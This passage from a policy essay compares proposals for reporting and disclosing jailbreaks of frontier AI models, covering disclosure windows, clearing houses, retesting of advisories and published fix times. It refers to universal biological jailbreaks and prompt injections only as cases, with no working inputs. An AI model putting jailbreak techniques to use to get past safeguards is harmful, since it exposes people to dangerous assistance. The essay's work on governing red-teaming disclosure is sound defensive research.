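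Making reports easier to send also lets in more bad ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad definitions can produce so many reports that recipients miss the serious ones. Cattell and colleagues expected finders and developers to settle most cases directly, but that was before AI-written reports flooded software projects. A center could automatically run each submitted input 30 times before anyone reads the report. This would remove many reports that nobody can reproduce, but it would also miss some attacks that work only occasionally. Specialists would still have to judge whether an answer about biology is accurate enough to be dangerous.

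FLARE-AI now provides the proposal's standard form and some of the routing, although it delivers reports to only a few organisations. In April 2025, Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* reported that the team was discussing a pilot of the proposed center with partners. Some co-authors of the proposal were affiliated with Google and Microsoft, but that doesn't commit either company to it, and Google still excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty.

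### Secrecy with an end date

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes in two steps, starting with four that each company could make now:

- **Narrower confidentiality agreements.** These would cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or the end of a disclosure period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- **A public severity standard.** An outside expert should be able to apply it and, ideally, hear appeals. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, which would then count in published statistics.
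- **Permanent reporting channels.** They would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- **Regular sharing between developers.** Companies would exchange data on jailbreaks and on the defences that work.

Some of these changes had begun before the essay appeared in August 2026. OpenAI had made its biology bounty permanent in July. Anthropic had offered a public form for reporting universal biological jailbreaks since at least March (*Public Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026) and had published its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The confidentiality terms for biology have changed least, although narrowing them would not require a new institution.

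The strongest objection is that even a general account of a biological or chemical jailbreak could help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing the main findings of safety tests in most cases, but sharing detailed threat models only within trusted networks. It makes an exception for findings that would themselves confirm a new biological threat or an exploitable weakness in a model.

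This exception justifies delaying publication, but not keeping every finding secret permanently. A notice could say that a researcher found a universal biological jailbreak of a named model in July and that an outside tester confirmed the fix in August. An attacker would learn almost nothing from it about how to repeat the attack. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, already withholds hazardous details from its public reports and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results.

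Legal liability is harder to deal with. A company may fear that a record of known jailbreaks will help someone sue it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* suggests giving legal protection to developers that submit their models to independent testing and address the risks it reveals. Unlike the safe harbours that companies offer researchers, this would protect the developer.

Legal protection for developers that receive flaw reports would have to depend on their fixing the flaws. Otherwise, a developer could collect reports, do nothing and still be safe from lawsuits. A dated retest by an outsider would be useful evidence that the developer had acted. Full immunity would also prevent people harmed by a jailbreak from suing. A narrower law could stop plaintiffs from using a report as evidence of negligence while the developer repairs the flaw within an agreed time, without affecting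 other claims.

The Frontier Model Forum also worries that companies would share fewer findings with each other if doing so triggered a duty to report them to a regulator. That is plausible, but a blanket exemption from reporting would let a company discuss a very dangerous jailbreak with its competitors without telling any authority. Governments could exempt routine sharing and still require notice of the few most severe findings.

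### Who would run a clearing house

As their second step, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, the coordinator for software bugs. It would check finders' identities, take their reports and grade them with help from outside specialists. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on each model.

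CNAS, a US think tank, would give much of this work to the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test them on other companies' models. They would rate its severity on four questions:

- How many kinds of request does it work for?
- Does it work only for single questions, or also for long tasks carried out by an agent?
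- How dangerous is the help it unlocks?
- How many people could obtain or repeat it?

The agencies would then decide what could be published and when. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

A process like this could have given officials a better basis for their decision on Claude Fable 5. Government agencies can also compare a jailbreak with secret intelligence that no independent body would see. But CNAS sets no deadline for them to allow publication. The NSA also exploits software flaws to spy on foreign targets, so it may have a reason to keep some findings to itself. If a jailbreak worked on both a US and a Chinese model, officials would have to decide whether to warn the Chinese developer, whose users might never hear of the flaw.

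The US government set up a clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities under an executive order of 2 June 2026, and Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* to take part. Jailbreaks may not count as cybersecurity vulnerabilities under the order, so the clearing house may not cover them.

The Frontier Model Forum offers a third arrangement, which the companies run themselves. Since March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have had a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which is the best evidence that competitors will share such material. The forum also credits the exchange with concrete security improvements, but it hasn't said how many jailbreaks members shared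 or how quickly anyone fixed them.

A related draft covers incidents and near misses rather than flaws found in testing. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange that would study what went wrong and publish advice and reusable tests. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to legal and security limits. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance behind the draft.

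Biosecurity already has a working precedent for handling shared flaws. Companies that make DNA use screening tools to catch orders for dangerous sequences, and those tools often share weaknesses because they rely on the same public data. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes how a consortium founded in 2024 coordinates the response. This is encouraging for flaws that transfer between AI models, although DNA screening is a much smaller field.

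#### Competition law and small developers

Competitors that exchange information can break competition law. The Frontier Model Forum tries to avoid this by limiting what members share and allowing them to use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. The Forum says these arrangements ensure compliance, but no court has made that assessment. An independent clearing house would reduce the risk, because developers would receive reports from it and have less need to talk to each other. The clearing house should also set the bounties, because if the largest developers agreed on what to pay for a jailbreak, they could appear to be fixing the price of researchers' work.

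Small developers have fewer people to handle reports of flaws. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main jailbreak channels day and night, which a company with ten employees can't do. The forum's agreement so far covers six of the largest AI companies, though the forum plans to try sharing with others. A clearing house could charge developers according to their size and give small ones tested examples for training their filters. Otherwise a small company would receive the same report and deadline as Google without the staff to act on it.

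#### The risk of theft

A clearing house that stored every unfixed jailbreak would be an obvious target for criminals and spies. FLARE-AI avoids this by keeping no central copy, but an organisation that retests attacks needs the working inputs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearing house to store shared datasets for training filters, which would make it an even more attractive target.

The risk would be smaller if the clearing house kept only the dates, severity and status of each flaw, while a few approved testers held the inputs on separate systems. Stolen inputs for hosted models would become much less useful as developers blocked them. Inputs for open-weight models would stay useful to a thief for years, so they would need the strictest protection.

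### The proposals compared

| | Cattell and colleagues | *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* | Barton-Cooper and Gleave | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The developer | A coordination center | An independent clearing house | Two US agencies | Member companies |
| What starts the window | Not specified | Not specified | Notice to all affected developers | Not specified | No public window |
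| What ends it | Not specified | A date set by the center, which it can extend | The end of a limited embargo | Government approval | No public window |
| Who judges the flaw | The developer, then a panel on appeal | Tags help recipients set priorities | The clearing house and outside specialists | The government | Not specified |
| Who else hears of it | The panel, if there is an appeal | Other affected companies and government agencies | Relevant government bodies | Other US agencies | Nobody outside the membership so far |
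| What becomes public | A catalogue of accepted flaws | Known flaws and developers' responses | A general account and statistics for each model | Whatever the government approves | Progress updates without counts |
| Who retests | An automated system, periodically | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | The agencies, but only when they receive the report | Nobody specified |

The biggest disagreement is over who controls publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right to prefer an independent body, because developers and governments can both have reasons to keep a flaw secret after the danger has passed. CNAS has the better procedure for receiving reports, since testing a jailbreak on other models immediately shows who needs to know. An independent clearing house could adopt that procedure.

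Only Cattell and colleagues include regular retesting. Without retesting, a clearing house that published how long developers took to fix flaws would have to rely on each developer's claim that the fix worked.

### Whether 30, 60 or 90 days makes sense

A fixed disclosure deadline suits AI models less well than software because a finder can publish a general description of a flaw long before releasing an input that triggers it. The deadline should therefore apply to the description, and when to release the input should depend on a retest and on how dangerous the input is.

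For a hosted model, a simple rule would be

P = min(F + g, D)

where P is the day the finder may publish the general account, F is the day a retest confirms the fix, g is the extra time for other companies that host the model, and D is the deadline. P, F and D are counted in days from the report, and g is a number of days added to F. Suppose D is 30 and g is 7. For the variant of the ChatGPT attack that Dropbox reported, which OpenAI blocked within five days, publication could have come by day 12 if someone had retested it straight away. A 90-day window would have added 78 days of secrecy after most of the danger had passed.

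The rule looks less attractive for the original ChatGPT attack, because nobody saw its inputs fail until day 127. Publishing on day 30 would have warned users two months earlier than the actual 90-day window did, but it would also have given skilled attackers a hint while the attack still worked. A developer that needs a new kind of safeguard should therefore be able to ask for an extension, and someone else should decide whether to grant it.

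The disclosure window should start when the finder sends a reproducible report to a published address. If it started only when the developer replied, xAI's window for the jailbreak Barton-Cooper reported in 2025 might never have started. An appeal should not pause the window, because a developer could then gain time by disputing every report.

A transferable flaw needs a longer disclosure deadline because not everyone is safe until the slowest developer has fixed it. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each have an 80 percent chance of fixing a flaw within 30 days, independently of one another. The chance that all five finish in time is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If each has a 95 percent chance of finishing within 60 days, the chance that all five do rises to about 77 percent. A shared 60-day deadline is therefore more realistic than a 30-day one, but at least one developer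 will still often miss it.

All the developers should also agree on one publication date, because a company that fixes the flaw early and announces the details would expose users of the slower companies' models. Chainguard's early release of the PHP patch created a similar risk.

For an open-weight model, a short delay gives hosting companies time to add filters and the developer time to warn users, but a longer delay does little for people who run their own copies. Some of these models can be misused with little or no jailbreaking. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a test of 52 models, even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts about dangerous biology. A finder can reasonably publish an overall result like this without waiting for a fix.

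Disclosure of product flaws can follow the rules for ordinary software, where Project Zero's deadline will fall from 90 days to 30 by 2028. If the vendor refuses to change the behaviour, the finder can publish immediately.

In the table, "proposal" marks terms taken from Barton-Cooper and Gleave or from the 34-author plan, and "practice" marks existing software rules. "Inference" marks terms that these proposals don't include but that seem to follow from the evidence on fixes.

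| Type of flaw | Who hears first | When a general account may appear | When the working input may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer (practice) and relevant government bodies (proposal) | After a fix or a set period (proposal), with a limit of 30 days unless an outsider grants an extension (inference) | After a successful retest, and never if it would reveal dangerous biology or chemistry (inference) |
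| Transferable flaw | All affected developers at once (proposal) | On one shared date, about 60 days after the report (inference), with extensions possible (proposal) | After every affected developer passes a retest (inference) |
| Open-weight model | The developer and hosting services (proposal) | After 30 days, whether or not a new version exists (inference) | Rarely, while many people still run the model (inference) |
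| Product around a model | The vendor (practice) | After 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 (practice), or at once if the vendor refuses to fix it (inference) | With the details, under the same software rules (practice) |

The 30-day limit for hosted models is the least certain of these numbers. It rests on two fixes that took less than three weeks and on Anthropic's estimate that adjusting a filter takes 1 to 10 days. Both companies had strong safeguards and large staffs. A developer that has no filter yet could need months. A clearing house should start with 30 days as a default and revise it once it has data on how long fixes actually take.

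Urgent cases need a first response sooner than any of these windows requires. Anthropic says it will begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in its most severe class, such as one already causing devastating damage to power grids. The Frontier Model Forum reasonably warns against deadlines that assume a company has already finished its investigation. A developer could send a short warning within a day or two and the full explanation weeks later.

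### Retesting and marking advisories as expired

An advisory, or public notice about a flaw, should give the AI model's version, the safeguards in place, the date of the test and the number of attempts. SecureBio already states which configurations it tested and when it had access, and it publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind. The developer would need to give testers an identifier that changes whenever the model or its filters change. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether two tests of "Claude Fable 5" involved the same system.

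Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the examples from each accepted report and rerunning them periodically, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next. 0DIN already does something similar with its catalogue of old jailbreaks. Retests should also include reworded inputs, and the developer shouldn't be the only one running them. US government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June 2026 fix, which shows that outside retests are practical when the stakes are high.

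The number of tests would be manageable. Suppose a clearing house has 200 advisories and developers release ten relevant models a year. Testing each advisory 30 times on each model would take 60,000 attempts a year and would usually reveal an attack that works more than 10 percent of the time. Testing each one 300 times would catch most attacks that work 1 percent of the time, but would take 600,000 attempts. If only the 20 most serious advisories got 300 attempts per model and the rest got 30, the total would be 114,000. Computers could do most of the testing, but experts would have to check some of the answers.

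An advisory for Tansy might change as follows.

| Date of test | System | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Tansy 2 | The original input works in 80 of 100 attempts | Active |
| 24 March 2025 | Tansy 2 with a new filter | The original fails, but reworded versions work in 30 of 100 attempts | Input blocked, technique still works |
| 15 September 2025 | Tansy 3 | Original and reworded inputs fail in all 300 attempts | Not reproduced on Tansy 3 |
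| 2 November 2026 | Tansy 3 | A different technique works | New advisory, linked to this one |

"Not reproduced" is more accurate than "fixed" because it describes what the tester saw, and the attack may work again later, as some attacks on GPT-3.5 did. Withdrawing a model shouldn't permanently close an advisory, because the model can return, as Fable 5 did after 19 days.

If nobody retests a flaw, its advisory should show when someone last confirmed the flaw, and its status should change to "unconfirmed" after, say, six months. The status shouldn't be "expired", because with the rough 140-day half-life for fixed GPT-3.5 prompts, about 41 percent would still work after 180 days. For an open-weight model, the advisory should stay active for each tested version, because the downloaded copies don't change.

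Severity ratings, such as those on Anthropic's draft scale, can also go out of date, so the advisory should date the rating separately from the test.

Making statuses public is also risky, because attackers could use a list of techniques that still work. For dangerous flaws, the clearing house could give the current status only to affected companies and government testers, and publish totals for everyone else. It should be more open about most prompt injections, because the companies at risk need to know whether their current assistant is vulnerable.

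### Publishing times to fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want fix times published, but these would be useful only if every company measured them in the same way. Companies should measure from the day they receive a report to the first outside retest that confirms the fix, and they must keep reports that never led to a fix in the figures.

Suppose a developer receives ten reports, fixes six in a median of five days and leaves four open after 90 days. It could truthfully advertise a median time to fix of five days. The share of reported flaws it fixed within 90 days, 60 percent, would be more informative.

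A company can also shorten its time to fix a flaw by blocking a whole subject. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting the rate at which safeguards block harmless prompts alongside how well they work. Companies that publish times to fix should also publish this rate from before and after each fix. Readers could then see whether a company repaired the flaw quickly or mostly stopped answering questions about biology.

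Raw counts of jailbreaks could make the companies that search hardest for them look less secure. A developer with a generous bounty and 1,000 testers will probably receive more reports than one that ignores them. Published counts should therefore include the number of testers or attempts. Independent comparisons, such as the one in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, provide a check because they test several developers' models under the same conditions and don't depend on company records.

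Developers have little reason to publish unflattering figures, but large customers could require them to. SecureBio suggests that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. Without waiting for Congress to create a clearing house, the government could also use its contracts to require that developers accept outside retests and publish how long they take to fix flaws.
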